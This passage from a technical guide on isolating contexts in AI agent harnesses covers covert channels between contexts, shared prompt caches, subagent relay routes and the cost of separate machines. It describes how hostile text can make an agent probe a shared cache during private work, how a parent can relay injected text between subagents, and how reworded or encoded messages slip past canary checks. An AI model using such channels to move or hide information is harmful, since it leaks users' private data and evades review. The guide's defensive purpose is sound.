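The reviewer can find channels between contexts A and B by listing every credential and network destination each context has, then marking any service that A can write to and B can read. Planting a random string in A's data and searching for it in B's prompts will catch direct copying, but not a message that A's agent has reworded or encoded. Giving the contexts separate accounts and blocking every destination they don't need is a stronger remedy. If both have to work on one repository, the builder can add the flow through that repository to the model as permitted.

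### Harm that the policy permits

A system can correctly follow a flawed policy. Gu and colleagues don't count a cache shared within an organisation as a vulnerability if the provider documents it. Sun and Xiao argue that sharing a cache this widely is unsafe for agents, because hostile text can make an agent probe the cache while it handles private data. Both groups agree on what the cache does but disagree about which information flows a provider should allow.

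The same question applies to parents and subagents, because a parent can relay hostile text from one subagent to another without breaking any rule. With ten subagents, a policy that lets each one exchange text with the parent permits 20 flows, which create 90 indirect routes from one subagent to another.

A reviewer can have a program list every chain of permitted flows, then ask for each chain whether the team would accept a direct message carrying the same information from the first context to the last. If not, the policy has to change. The remedies for label creep also work here, such as having the parent write B's instructions before it reads A's report. Testing the harness more thoroughly against the existing policy won't help, because the harness already follows that policy.

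### Separate machines or verified sharing

Running A and B on different machines, each with its own databases, credentials and provider accounts, removes most of what a reviewer would otherwise have to verify. This is close to OpenClaw's advice to use separate gateways for people who don't trust each other.

The cost of separation grows with the number of contexts. If each machine costs $20 a month, 30 teams would cost $7,200 a year, plus the work of keeping 30 installations up to date. Most of the cost of verification is engineers' time, and every change to the shared code adds more. The information-flow work on seL4 took 51 person-months, so for a few dozen teams, separation is probably cheaper than verifying a whole harness. An approval store is much smaller, but verifying it doesn't protect the files, queues and caches around it.

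Providers may also limit how many accounts a builder can have. Sun and colleagues report that Anthropic allows an organisation 100 workspaces, and that OpenAI separates caches by organisation but doesn't sell extra organisations through self-service. A harness with 500 users therefore can't give each user their own workspace within a single Anthropic organisation.

For prompt caches, Sun and Xiao measured both choices. The table shows how much work two servers completed at full load, as a percentage of what they managed with unprotected sharing:

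| Workload | Separate cache for each account | Isonomy's shared cache |
|---|---|---|
| Requests mostly repeat their own account's text | 94.5% | 98.4% |
| Many requests use documents common to several accounts | 80.2% | 97.7% |

Isonomy's advantage comes with about 6,100 more lines of code and a weaker kind of evidence that accounts are isolated. In its tests, probes trying to distinguish hits from misses had an estimated score of at most 0.07, where 0 is guessing and 1 is certainty, compared with up to 0.98 without protection. A separate cache for each account needs no such estimate because it allows no hits between accounts.

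Subagents are harder to separate because they exist to exchange work with a parent. A builder can still run each one in its own process and let it communicate with the parent only through a small interface, which leaves much less shared code to verify. After any such change, the reviewer has to ask the five questions again, because two machines that use the same API key may still share a prompt cache and a rate limit, and the same person may be answering approval requests from both.
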